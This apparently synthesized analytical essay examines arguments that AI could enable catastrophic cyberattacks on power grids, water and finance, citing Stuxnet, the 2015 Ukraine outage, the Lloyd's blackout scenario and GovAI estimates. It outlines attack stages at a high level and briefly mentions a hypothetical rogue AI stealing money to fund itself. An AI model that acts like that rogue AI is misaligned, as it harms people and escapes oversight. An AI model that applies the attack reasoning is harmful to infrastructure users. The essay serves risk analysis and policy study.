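# How Catastrophic-Risk Analysts Argue That AI Could Enable Attacks on Infrastructure

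## What is the claim, and what does an attack on infrastructure involve?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, water and payments. Computers run most of it. Spies and criminals have broken into those computers for decades, but they have mostly taken information or money, and few known intrusions have damaged equipment or cut off power. Frontier-risk analysts, the researchers and organisations that study how the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophes, claim that AI could make attacks on physical infrastructure so much easier, larger or more frequent that one attack, or many together, becomes a catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, is the best-known statement of the wider case that AI could cause catastrophes.

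A single huge attack requires a target whose loss would be catastrophic and an attacker who can bring it down and keep it down. A long series of smaller attacks only has to cause damage faster than defenders can repair it. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) make this second case in *The End of the Gray Zone?*. They accept that the effects of past cyberattacks were often temporary and reversible, but attribute this to human limits: how fast analysts can develop targets, how many campaigns a team can run at once, and how quickly it can replace a tool after using it. They argue that AI lifts these limits. They propose comparing the velocity of attack with the velocity of recovery, written Va/Vr. Once attackers break things faster than defenders can restore them, brief outages merge into a nearly permanent one. This argument depends on attacks on physical equipment speeding up as attacks on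 office computers have, and plants differ from offices in ways that affect whether that will happen.

### Office networks and control systems

A power company uses at least two kinds of computer system. Its information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. Its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical processes, such as opening and closing circuit breakers, running pumps and keeping a boiler at the right pressure. An industrial control system is the OT that runs a particular plant or network, such as a substation or a water works.

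NIST, the US government's standards institute, described how operational technology (OT) differs from office IT in its 2023 guide to OT security. IT departments usually put the confidentiality of data first, while OT operators put safety first, then availability, and confidentiality last. An office can reboot a server at short notice, but a plant may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the operator need to test a software update before anyone installs it. Office computers last three to five years, while OT components often last ten to fifteen and whole systems can last more than twenty, so old plants may run on software that its makers no longer support and nobody can patch.

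An attacker inside a utility's office network can read email, steal customer records or lock the billing system, but none of these actions controls the physical equipment. To do that, the attacker has to get into the control network, which a careful operator keeps separate, and know what to do there. The separation has weakened because operators have replaced isolated, specialised equipment with ordinary networked computers to get remote access and links to head office. Office networks also tend to hold documents that describe the plant.

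### From intrusion to physical effect

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an industrial attack into two stages. "Kill chain" is a military term for the sequence of steps an attack has to complete. The first stage looks like ordinary espionage. Attackers research the target, get into a network, set up a way to keep their access, and then explore the network to collect information about the plant and how its staff run it. Many intrusions stop at this point because the intruder only wanted information. As far as Assante and Lee could establish, this was true of Havex, a malicious program that gathered data from thousands of sites over at least three years but went no further.

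In the second stage, attackers turn that information into something that works on one particular plant. They develop a capability, test it on similar or identical equipment, and then deliver it and carry out the attack. Development mostly happens on the attackers' premises, where the defender can't see it, and may take a long time. Assante and Lee judged that knocking a control system out of service is much easier than steering a physical process to a chosen result or keeping the ability to attack again. The difficulty of attacking again is a problem for the argument from Va/Vr, because doing damage faster than it can be repaired requires repeated attacks.

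The main obstacle for an attacker is that engineers build each plant around its own process. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell scholar of technology and security, argued in International Security's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that much of the detailed knowledge of a control system is tacit. Engineers pass it to one another without writing it down, so an attacker can't get it by stealing files. The attacker has to send someone to learn it, which is expensive and risky. Niskin similarly noted in *Webs of Deception* (2025) that the people who maintain a plant often live near it, while a foreign attacker has to map it from afar.

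Safety systems are another obstacle. Many plants that handle dangerous materials have separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a reading, such as pressure, crosses a set limit. Engineers traditionally kept this equipment apart from the normal controls, so that a failure in one would not disable the other. Some newer designs connect the two, and Assante and Lee warned that this greatly reduces the work an attacker has to do. Wyman, in a paper in Idaho National Laboratory's library, reasoned that because the worst harm is physical, operators can add protection in the plant itself as well as in its computers. A mechanical relief valve, for instance, has no software to attack. And if all the computers fail, staff can sometimes run the process by hand.

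Much real infrastructure is less secure than this suggests. In *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2017 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake described control systems that run on older computers and that utilities cannot update, devices that anyone can reach from the public internet, and weak log-in checks (poor passwords are one example). An exposed control device may let an attacker skip the first stage. Some control equipment is also so fragile that an intruder can break it by accident while looking around. Small operators are the worst placed to defend themselves. Niskin wrote *Webs of Deception* for them because communities depend on them for water and electricity and they have far fewer resources than a sophisticated attacker.

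Knake judged that disrupting the US grid would be "extremely difficult but not impossible". It would take months of planning and a team with a broad range of skills, which suggested that the attacker would likely be a state. But Knake also thought security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. The difficulty therefore lay largely in assembling the expertise and time, both of which AI might supply.

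### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the usual benchmark for how much preparation a physically damaging attack can take. Researchers discovered this malicious software in 2010, and it sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Slayton attributes it to the United States and Israel. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in late 2009 or early 2010. These machines often broke, but usually at a lower rate, and Stuxnet was a possible cause.

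The fullest technical account is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Langner, a control-system security specialist who had studied the code in his own laboratory. He concluded that the developers needed a state's resources to gather intelligence, get into the plant and, most of all, test the software, which was too complex to work untested. Empty centrifuges behave differently from those containing uranium gas, so a realistic test required a working set with real gas inside, which organised criminals and terrorists cannot build.

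It is unclear how much this effort achieved. Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years, while Slayton estimated less than three months. Langner also thought the attackers could have wrecked many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly so that Iranian engineers would blame themselves. If he is right, such an attack could do more damage than Stuxnet did at Natanz.

Langner also did not think that later attackers would need a state behind them. He thought they could give up some sophistication and reliability and go after easier targets. Natanz is unique, but power plants, substations and chemical plants use standard control products from a handful of vendors in each industry, so lessons from one site may carry over to others. This is in tension with Slayton's point about tacit knowledge, but both can be partly right, since engineers put the standard parts together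 differently from site to site. The catastrophe argument depends heavily on how much an attacker can reuse from one plant to the next, because an attacker who has to start again at every site will struggle to hit many at once.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. (A customer is usually a household or a business, so more people than that lost power.) The official US account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, relies on interviews with staff because the investigators could not review the technical evidence themselves. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

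E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes the preparation in more detail. E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats, and Lee and Assante wrote the analysis with Tim Conway. The attackers seem to have been inside the power companies' networks for more than six months before the attack. They entered through the office networks, stole passwords, crossed into the control networks and learned to operate three different control systems. They then used the companies' own software to open circuit breakers, taking at least 27 substations offline. Malware helped them get in and slowed the recovery, but people operating the controls remotely caused the outage.

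The attackers had also disabled equipment that staff would have used to restore power remotely. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but they were still running their networks under constraints when US investigators reported two months later. E-ISAC rated the impact on the power system as "low" on a macro scale because few of Ukraine's consumers lost power, and only briefly, but it acknowledged that the three companies probably considered the impact critical.

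Other grids may not recover as quickly. Knake reported that most experts thought the complexity of the US grid would make it hard to switch to manual operation, and that some newer systems might not allow it at all. Even so, neither Natanz nor Ukraine came close to a catastrophe, which would seem to require a very large population to lose an essential service for long enough that people start to die or institutions stop working.

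### How bad is "catastrophic"?

People in this debate use the word "catastrophic" for events that differ in size by several orders of magnitude. The definition in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most capable AI models, is near the low end. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives large-scale attacks on power grids or financial systems as an example. However, the law's clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack on a grid in which a person directs the AI system would seem to fall outside that clause.

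A threshold of $1 billion for a catastrophe is low when applied to blackouts. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States affected fifty million people and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to figures Knake cites, yet few people would call it a catastrophe in the sense that worries frontier-risk analysts. Others in the debate set the threshold at $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". They also discuss existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover.

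An attack on infrastructure could also be catastrophic by starting a war. Knake expected that a large attack on the US grid would probably lead to conventional military action, so even a blackout that engineers could fix in days might lead to a much worse conflict. Bahrami and colleagues also consider conflict between states, but they ask whether an attack could have lasting effects on a country's vital interests and change what its government does, which could happen without mass death.

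Someone who expects a billion-dollar attack within a few years may not disagree with someone who thinks a civilisation-ending one is far-fetched, because the two claims concern different scales of harm. The Ukrainian outage is decent evidence that a skilled team can cut off power to a region, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone could keep a continent without power for a month.

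### The two groups and their evidence

Frontier-risk analysts start from what AI systems can do, or may soon be able to do, and work out the worst that could follow. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as asking "what could go wrong?" before it happens, and they acknowledge that some of their scenarios are more likely than others. The approach makes sense for an unprecedented danger, because waiting for the first example could mean serious harm. It is weakest when it infers from a model's skill with software that the model could disrupt machinery. A model's score on a hacking test does not show whether it could work out how a particular plant's engineers run their pumps.

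OT practitioners, the engineers, operators and incident responders who run or defend industrial control systems, start from past incidents and from how plants work. Few successful attacks are on record. By Knake's figures, US utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Department of Energy in 2016, none of which affected customers, while 41 weather events cut power to 5.2 million customers. But past attacks were limited by the people available to carry them out, a limit AI may remove. The record is also incomplete. Assante and Lee noted that operators often cannot see what is happening on their own control networks and have little forensic evidence after an incident.

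The two groups do not always worry about the same thing. Robert Lee co-wrote the kill-chain paper and now runs the OT security company Dragos. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he is mainly concerned with the AI that companies are installing in their own plants. He worries that a vital system might stop working because its supplier goes bankrupt, or that operations might become so complex that nobody can work out why something failed. He hardly mentions attackers using AI.

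General cybersecurity research does not settle the matter either. Scholars tend to think attackers have the advantage online, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found no consensus on this even before considering AI, and *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concluded that the net effect of AI tools on attack and defence "is not predetermined".

Many of the people describing the threat also have a commercial interest in it. An AI company that warns about its model's hacking ability is also advertising it, and one that plays down the danger is protecting its sales. Lee's essay recommends the Dragos Platform. Assante co-founded a control-system security firm. Bahrami works at Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for offensive hacking, and Chang works at Cisco, which sells security products. Such interests do not always lead people to raise the alarm, though. In 2015 Assante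 and Lee, who had their own security companies, argued that industrial control networks are easier to defend than office networks.

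## How do Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety reach a catastrophe?

Hendrycks and colleagues cover many dangers in their 2023 overview, from engineered pandemics to AI systems that escape human control. Attacks on infrastructure get four paragraphs, in a section called "Cyberwarfare". The authors were writing for a wide audience and kept the style simple, so some steps of the argument are implicit. In order, the steps are:

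1. AI makes cyberattacks more accessible, successful, fast, stealthy and potent, and lets attackers run more of them at once.
2. AI may strengthen attack more than defence. If it does, cyberattacks become more common.
3. Cyberattacks can destroy physical systems that societies depend on, such as electricity grids and water supplies.
4. AI helps attackers hide who they are. Attackers who expect to stay hidden have less reason to fear retaliation, so attacks become more likely.
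5. A victim may blame the wrong party and strike back at it, which widens the conflict.
6. A wider war could be a catastrophe, possibly an existential one.

Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety describe two routes to catastrophe, one through physical damage and one through war. They address the severity of the physical damage in a single sentence, which says that attacks using AI could be deadly for the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure. They do not estimate how many people one attack would cut off, or for how long. They develop the route through war further, and in a later section they link cyberattacks to existential risk only because cyberattacks could make war more likely.

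### What supports each step

In 2023, the claim that AI improves attacks was a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues explained how it might happen, for example that AI could find more serious software flaws and attackers could run millions of copies in parallel, but they gave no case of it happening. There is now some evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, mostly by accelerating methods that attackers already used. Its effect on the number of attacks is unknown, partly because better detection would also make attacks look more frequent. The claim that AI makes attacks more potent matters most for physical damage, but it has the least support. The only example in the 2023 section is an attacker hijacking AI weapons, which has little to do with attacks on power stations.

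Hendrycks and his coauthors rely on the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as their example of physical destruction, but it interrupted the power for only a few hours. Stuxnet would have been better evidence that software can wreck equipment.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call it "unclear" whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, so their argument is conditional at this point. On hidden attackers, they cite one study, by Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues, of the threat that attackers using AI pose to organisations. The remaining steps, from weaker deterrence to a wider war, are plausible but conjectural, and they give no example of a country that retaliated against the wrong state after a cyberattack.

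### Attribution and escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues say that physically damaging cyberattacks are rare because they are acts of war and bring a full military response. Their own example fits this explanation poorly, since neither the Ukrainian outage nor Stuxnet led to such a response. Something other than fear of retaliation, most obviously difficulty, may explain why these attacks are rare. Fear of retaliation may still deter much larger attacks, since Knake expected one on the US grid to bring conventional military action. In that case, anonymity would matter mainly for the largest attacks, which victims would investigate hardest.

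Anonymity also does not clearly lead to mistaken retaliation, because a government that does not know who attacked it has a reason to wait. It would retaliate against the wrong country only if it mistakenly felt sure who was responsible or believed that waiting was too dangerous.

The speed of automated responses could create that second situation. In the section after "Cyberwarfare", the paper discusses MonsterMind. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing this system to detect and block attacks on American infrastructure automatically. Some suggested that it might later strike back without human involvement. If several countries had systems like this, a false alarm could start a war before anyone checked it. The paper compares this with 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on.

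Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, makes a related argument in *Tipping the Scales*. If AI could run a whole attack at machine speed, a country without automated defences might suffer irreversible harm while its diplomats were still talking. Withers also gives a reason why states might attack. Sophisticated cyberattacks now take months to prepare, which makes them hard to time with a military operation and helps explain why they played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI shortened the preparation, they would be more useful in a first strike. This route to war does not depend on anyone blaming the wrong country, so it has one fewer weak step than the 2023 version, but it does depend on AI automating the hardest parts of an attack.

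Withers also gives some support to the claim about stealth. Human operators usually have to stay in contact with the systems they have broken into, and defenders can spot that traffic. Such traffic was central to working out the extent of the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers compromised widely used network software. An AI system that could adapt without instructions would produce less of it.

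### Who the attacker is

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) discuss attacks on infrastructure in their chapter on the AI race, under military competition. Their chapter on malicious use covers terrorists and disturbed individuals, but its main examples are pandemics, rogue AI agents and propaganda.

Second, Hendrycks and his coauthors concede that physically damaging infrastructure through a cyberattack is difficult enough to be "perhaps only within the capability of nation-states". The Center for AI Safety leaves this out of its online summary of the paper, though it still lists the attacks under the AI race. The full text mostly describes states attacking one another and misjudging who did it, but someone who reads only the summary, which mentions "more accessible" attacks that could cripple power grids, might conclude that the paper expects terrorists to black out cities.

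The concession also weakens the argument about attribution, because the victim has few suspects if only a few states can damage a grid.

In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a danger to infrastructure that involves no attacker. They expect companies and governments to hand more and more work to AI, perhaps including the running of energy grids. People might then lose the skills to do this work, and switching the AI off could become too costly even if it began to behave dangerously. They propose keeping AI out of settings where shutting it down would be very costly or infeasible, such as critical infrastructure. Robert Lee has a similar concern about the AI that companies install in their own plants. A hostile state could still use AI to break into infrastructure that runs without it, and better defences against hackers would not prevent operators from coming to depend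 on AI.

### How *Superintelligence Strategy* changes the argument

Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a different likely attacker in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats advanced AI as a national security problem. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. The paper discusses attacks on infrastructure once as terrorism and once as a possible weapon of states.

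In their 2025 discussion of terrorism, they accept that only states or highly skilled operatives can now carry out an operation like Stuxnet. But they argue that AI could give this ability to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. AI programs would search continuously for weaknesses, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on several targets, so the attacker would need fewer experts. This is a change from 2023, when they treated the need for skill as a limit on who could attack.

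The 2025 paper is also more specific about lasting damage. Attackers might remotely burn out transformers, which can take years to replace, or let contaminated water reach the public. Switching to manual operation, as Ukraine's operators did, would not help much if the equipment were destroyed. This makes the direct route to catastrophe more credible than it was in the earlier paper.

The evidence that rogue actors could do this is thin, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security that malicious actors could use AI to exploit weaknesses in these systems, but AI that finds flaws in software mostly helps an attacker gain access. Their examples describe what would happen to the equipment once attackers controlled it. They do not explain how AI would supply the unwritten knowledge of a particular plant that Slayton emphasised, or the realistic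 testing that Langner thought Stuxnet required.

The other discussion, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is much shorter. They list possible "superweapons" that AI might help a state to build, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy all of a rival's critical infrastructure. They call it "subnuclear" because it would give its owner a sweeping advantage without cancelling the rival's nuclear deterrent. They do not describe how it would work. It matters to their argument mainly because it would frighten other states. A government that thought its rival was close to having such a weapon might attack first, so a war could start before anyone had used the weapon against infrastructure.

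Hendrycks and his coauthors again say that AI may make attacks harder to trace, which could tempt attackers and raise the risk of conflict between great powers. The argument is stronger here because, if terrorist groups and small states can also damage a grid, there are more suspects, and a great power might blame its rival for a third party's attack.

Their policy for states is harder to reconcile with this worry. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that could let it dominate them. This could include cyberattacks on power plants that serve data centres. They see an advantage in some cyberattacks leaving few signs and causing little diplomatic fallout, whereas the 2023 paper warned that stealthy attacks could lead to retaliation against the wrong country. To limit the danger, they want states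 to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities.

### The proposed remedies

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using AI for defence, for instance to detect intruders or abnormal behaviour in software. The 2025 paper mostly tries to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to controlling uranium, and they propose three layers:

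- **Chips.** Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, track where the chips go and inspect data centres. The chips could check their own location and switch themselves off if someone smuggled them abroad.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who steals them can remove its safeguards. The authors want developers to protect them from terrorists and disloyal staff. They think that keeping out the most capable states is implausible.
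- **Access.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive abilities. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their AI to cause great harm.

These measures fit an argument about terrorists better than one about states, since a major power can build its own models. They may also help only temporarily, because in 2025 *Tipping the Scales* put foreign models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, only months behind the leading American ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an international limit on open-weight models and give expert skill in virology as an example of a threshold, but they do not suggest an equivalent for hacking in that proposal. None of the three layers repairs the old equipment that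 they say makes infrastructure so hard to defend.

### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

The 2025 paper also takes a firmer position on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The 2023 paper treated the balance as unclear, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang now write that attackers have a significant advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. Their policy depends on this claim, because they think technology should spread widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe.

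Their main reason is "patch lag", the delay between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. In infrastructure it can last years or even decades, largely for the reasons in NIST's account of OT, but also because other equipment may work only with the old version of the software. They contrast this with the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates. Patch lag is the best-supported part of their case. They add that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. This is a fair description of breaking into a network but less true of industrial sabotage, where the attacker still has to work out how the plant runs and get past its safety systems.

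The usual reply is that defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone exploits them. There is some evidence for this. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on live contests in which AI agents attacked other teams' systems while defending their own. When defenders also had to keep their services running, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that attackers always win, though it does not prove that the two sides were equal.

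Neither result applies easily to a power station. In the contests, a defender could repair a flaw as soon as an agent found it. *Cybersecurity AI* acknowledges that its contests do not directly reflect the long time real organisations take to install patches. Finding a flaw quickly is of limited use to an operator who cannot repair it until the next planned shutdown.

Discovering a flaw might protect a browser within days but leave an old control system more exposed than before. Withers points out in *Tipping the Scales* that attackers study new patches to learn which flaw each one fixes, then attack systems that haven't installed the patch. This usually takes days or weeks, and AI could shorten it. Installing every patch automatically is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed computers around the world.

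Withers judged in 2025 that AI tended to help defenders on the margin, because it lets them monitor large networks and respond at the speed of automated attacks. He says he discusses the dangers at greater length because a shift towards attackers would be so destabilising, not necessarily because the evidence for a shift is stronger. He gives three conditions under which attackers could gain more.

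Cost could favor attackers if the best results require a lot of computing power each time someone runs a model. A defender may be unable to afford to check everything, while an attacker can concentrate on one promising target. Withers notes that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so this matters mainly for the most advanced models, though it could still matter a great deal to a small water company.

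Another is the automation of whole attacks, which would remove the months of human work that now slow them down. The last is unreliability. An attacker can accept a tool that often fails, but a defender's tool may shut down the service it was supposed to protect when it fails. This especially affects OT operators, who put safety and availability first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that organisations in critical sectors that need reliability find AI tools for defence hard to adopt, because there are no standard ways to check their quality.

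*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens as both sides invest more in cybersecurity. Any advantage for defenders depends on their investing, which many organisations are slow to do. A large technology company can use the newest AI to check its own code, but a town's waterworks may have nobody to do this.

Giving defenders a head start would help with some of this. *Tipping the Scales* suggests releasing powerful tools in phases, so that the developers of the most important software can repair it before everyone has access to the tools. This would work less well if stronger AI systems missed some flaws that weaker ones find, because attackers could then use older models to find those flaws.

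Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a good case that defenders of infrastructure will benefit from AI more slowly than defenders of ordinary software. Their case that attackers will therefore cause lasting physical damage is weaker, because patch lag affects how easily attackers get in but is little evidence of what they can do afterwards. It also seems doubtful that infrastructure belongs in the same category as biology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in a footnote to a June 2026 essay that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a catastrophe there could be much worse.

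### Finance

These works cover finance much less than power or water. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. They use it as an analogy for an accidental war between automated weapons. Nobody in their account attacks the market, and they note that it quickly recovered. Elsewhere they imagine a rogue AI stealing from bank accounts to fund itself, much as North Korea already steals billions, but such theft would not stop the banks from working.

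The section on infrastructure in *Superintelligence Strategy* gives examples for power and water but none for banks or payments. Amodei does name finance as a target in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that the most capable AI systems could disrupt "the financial sector, critical infrastructure, and national security". He proposes requiring independent testers to assess powerful models for cyber risk and letting governments block those that fail. But he does not say who would attack the financial system, how they would do it or how long the disruption would last.

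None of this is a threat model for finance, which would specify the attacker, the route, the abilities required and the effect. Such a model would probably also have to explain how the damage could last. Share prices can recover within the day, as the Flash Crash showed, and a bank can often correct a false entry if it still has reliable records. A financial catastrophe would therefore seem to require an attack that also damaged those records, or that stopped payments for so long that people could not buy food or receive their wages.

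## How large could an attack be, and what would that scale require?

Analysts have examined attacks on the US power grid in more detail than attacks on any other system. The grid is also the obvious place to look for a very large attack because all sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors rely on electricity, as Knake noted for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### A scenario written for insurers

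*Business Blackout* (2015), the best-known worked example, describes a cyberattack that cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC. Lloyd's, a London insurance market, wanted to know what claims its insurers might face. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies designed the scenario with a panel of 30 experts, and Robert Lee of Dragos was one of the outside reviewers.

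In the story, an unnamed group hires programmers who spend months studying the industry, plant malicious software in power station control rooms and leave it dormant. They get into more than 100 sites, but protective equipment makes the attack unworkable at 57% of them. In the end they damage 50 generators in quick succession. The region has 676 large ones, so this is only about 7%, but losing them all at once starts a cascading blackout, a power failure that spreads as each failed part overloads or disconnects others. The researchers modelled three variants:

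| Variant | Generators damaged | Time until 90% of power is back | Average time without power | Direct losses | Lost US output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Slower recovery | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The standard and slower-recovery variants damage the same number of generators, but losses more than double when recovery takes longer. The total therefore depends heavily on how fast engineers restore power, which is also the least certain part of the scenario. More than 90% of the large generators are undamaged, and many of them could restart within about a day. Their owners keep them off because they do not know what wrecked the others and fear losing their own. This caution is plausible, but the scenario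 assumes it would hold even under great pressure to restore power.

Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but within the 1-in-200-year level of loss that insurers must be able to survive. The researchers sized the three variants to match the generating capacity that accidents or weather might knock out once in 50, 100 and 200 years. Those odds are therefore a poor guide to how often anyone would attempt such an attack, or succeed.

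The scenario also shows how a blackout spreads to other services. Pumps stop, so drinking water runs short. Electronic payments fail and few cash machines work. This is a more concrete route to a financial breakdown than Hendrycks and his co-authors offer, though the breakdown would probably end soon after the power came back. People die of heat, in accidents and when hospital generators fail, but the scenario's main loss figures are in dollars.

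### What $100 billion of damage would take

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, works backwards from the damage to the attack. Its paper *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* treats $100 billion of economic damage as a catastrophe and estimates that this would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

Other figures support this estimate. If 100 million people lost power for a week, they would go without it for 16.8 billion person-hours, at a cost of about $6 per person-hour. The direct losses in the Lloyd's scenario are about $7 per person-hour in all three variants. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* cites a report by Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group, which estimates that an outage affecting 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million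 a day. At that rate, GovAI's blackout would cost between about $90 billion and $140 billion if each customer represents two or three people.

GovAI describes such a blackout as four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the 2015 attack in Ukraine left over 200,000 people without power for several hours. If "several" means six, that is 1.2 million person-hours, and GovAI's blackout is 14,000 times as large. The official account gives 225,000 customers. If each represents two or three people, the ratio falls to about 5,000, which is still closer to four orders of magnitude than to three.

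Person-hours probably understate the difference, because an outage gets worse as it goes on. Phone networks can run on batteries for a few hours, and hospitals can run on diesel for longer, but not indefinitely. Lloyd's also found that indirect losses grow faster than the length of the blackout.

In 2026, a cyberattack blamed on hackers linked to Iran shut down a single small British generator for four days, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Iran-Linked Hackers Blamed for Cyberattack That Shut Down UK Power Plant*. The British government said there had been no risk to the wider energy system. By comparison, the $100 billion scenario requires an outage of about a week for nearly a third of the US population.

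GovAI examines two ways attackers could cause a prolonged blackout. They could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. The second approach would require them to stop engineers from restarting undamaged plants. The Lloyd's scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that the plants' owners would be cautious about restarting them.

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route. Attackers seem to be limited by their operational capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. This makes it harder to test AI models for the danger, because a developer could check for one rare skill much more easily than for the ability to run a large, secret organisation.

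### Why a hundred targets are harder than one

Lloyd's gives the engineering reasons in an annex on the difficulties attackers face. Many companies run the US grid, and their generators, control software and security differ. A method that works at one plant may fail at the next, so attackers must tailor the attack to each site or look for weaknesses that many sites share. To black out the whole country, they would have to repeat the effort in six more regions.

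Attackers also have to strike every site at about the same time. If generators failed one after another over several days, operators would notice after the first two or three and take the rest safely offline. The attackers therefore have to stay hidden at every site until the last one is ready, while routine updates fix some of the vulnerabilities they were relying on.

Staying hidden quickly gets harder as the number of sites grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each intrusion has a 2% chance of discovery before the attack, that these chances are independent, and that one discovery alerts everyone. The attacker's chance of staying hidden would be 98% with one site, about 24% with 70 sites (the minimum number of control rooms in the Lloyd's scenario), and under 2% with 200. Real defenders may not be so well organised. In the Lloyd's scenario, several companies notice odd traffic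 but don't tell one another, partly to protect their reputations.

Lloyd's judged that attackers would struggle to completely destroy large numbers of generators through software, and that engineers could eventually repair most of the damaged ones. Ukraine's grid operators restored power by hand within hours, although Knake doubted that American operators could do the same.

Money is a much smaller obstacle than the shortage of skilled people, time and secrecy. Lloyd's put the cost of the operation at "multiple millions of dollars", which many governments could easily afford.

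Shared technology could make the attacker's job easier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that automated attacks could hit thousands of systems at once and set off cascading failures across connected infrastructure. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike update, which it says caused over $5 billion in damage, as a sign of how fragile computer systems are. Nobody had to coordinate that failure, because the affected computers all ran the same product. Power stations are less alike. Lloyd's found significant standardisation among them, but was confident that their variety would limit the scale of an attack.

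Changes to the grid could make a large attack harder in some ways and easier in others. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that works for the US government, argues that solar panels and batteries spread generation across many more sites, so attackers have to disrupt many more targets to cause a blackout. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) reports that Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said a growing grid gives adversaries more to attack. These views can both be true, because attackers have more ways in but most lead only to small sites. Defenders would lose some of this advantage if a few companies came to control thousands of small sites remotely, and Johns Hopkins APL notes that such companies are already growing.

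A state can already attack dozens of small targets. MRO, one of the regional bodies responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, lists a coordinated attack in which the Russian state group Sandworm hit 30 small generation sites and damaged key equipment at one of them beyond repair. Thirty is at the low end of GovAI's range, and these sites were much smaller than the generators in the Lloyd's scenario.

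### Could AI supply the coordination?

Frontier-risk analysts reply that AI could provide the coordination. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI programs to coordinate attacks on several targets at once. The Center for AI Safety went further in a 2026 newsletter, arguing that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish on its own could effectively be a new superweapon, comparable to nuclear weapons in the harm it threatened and possibly easier to acquire.

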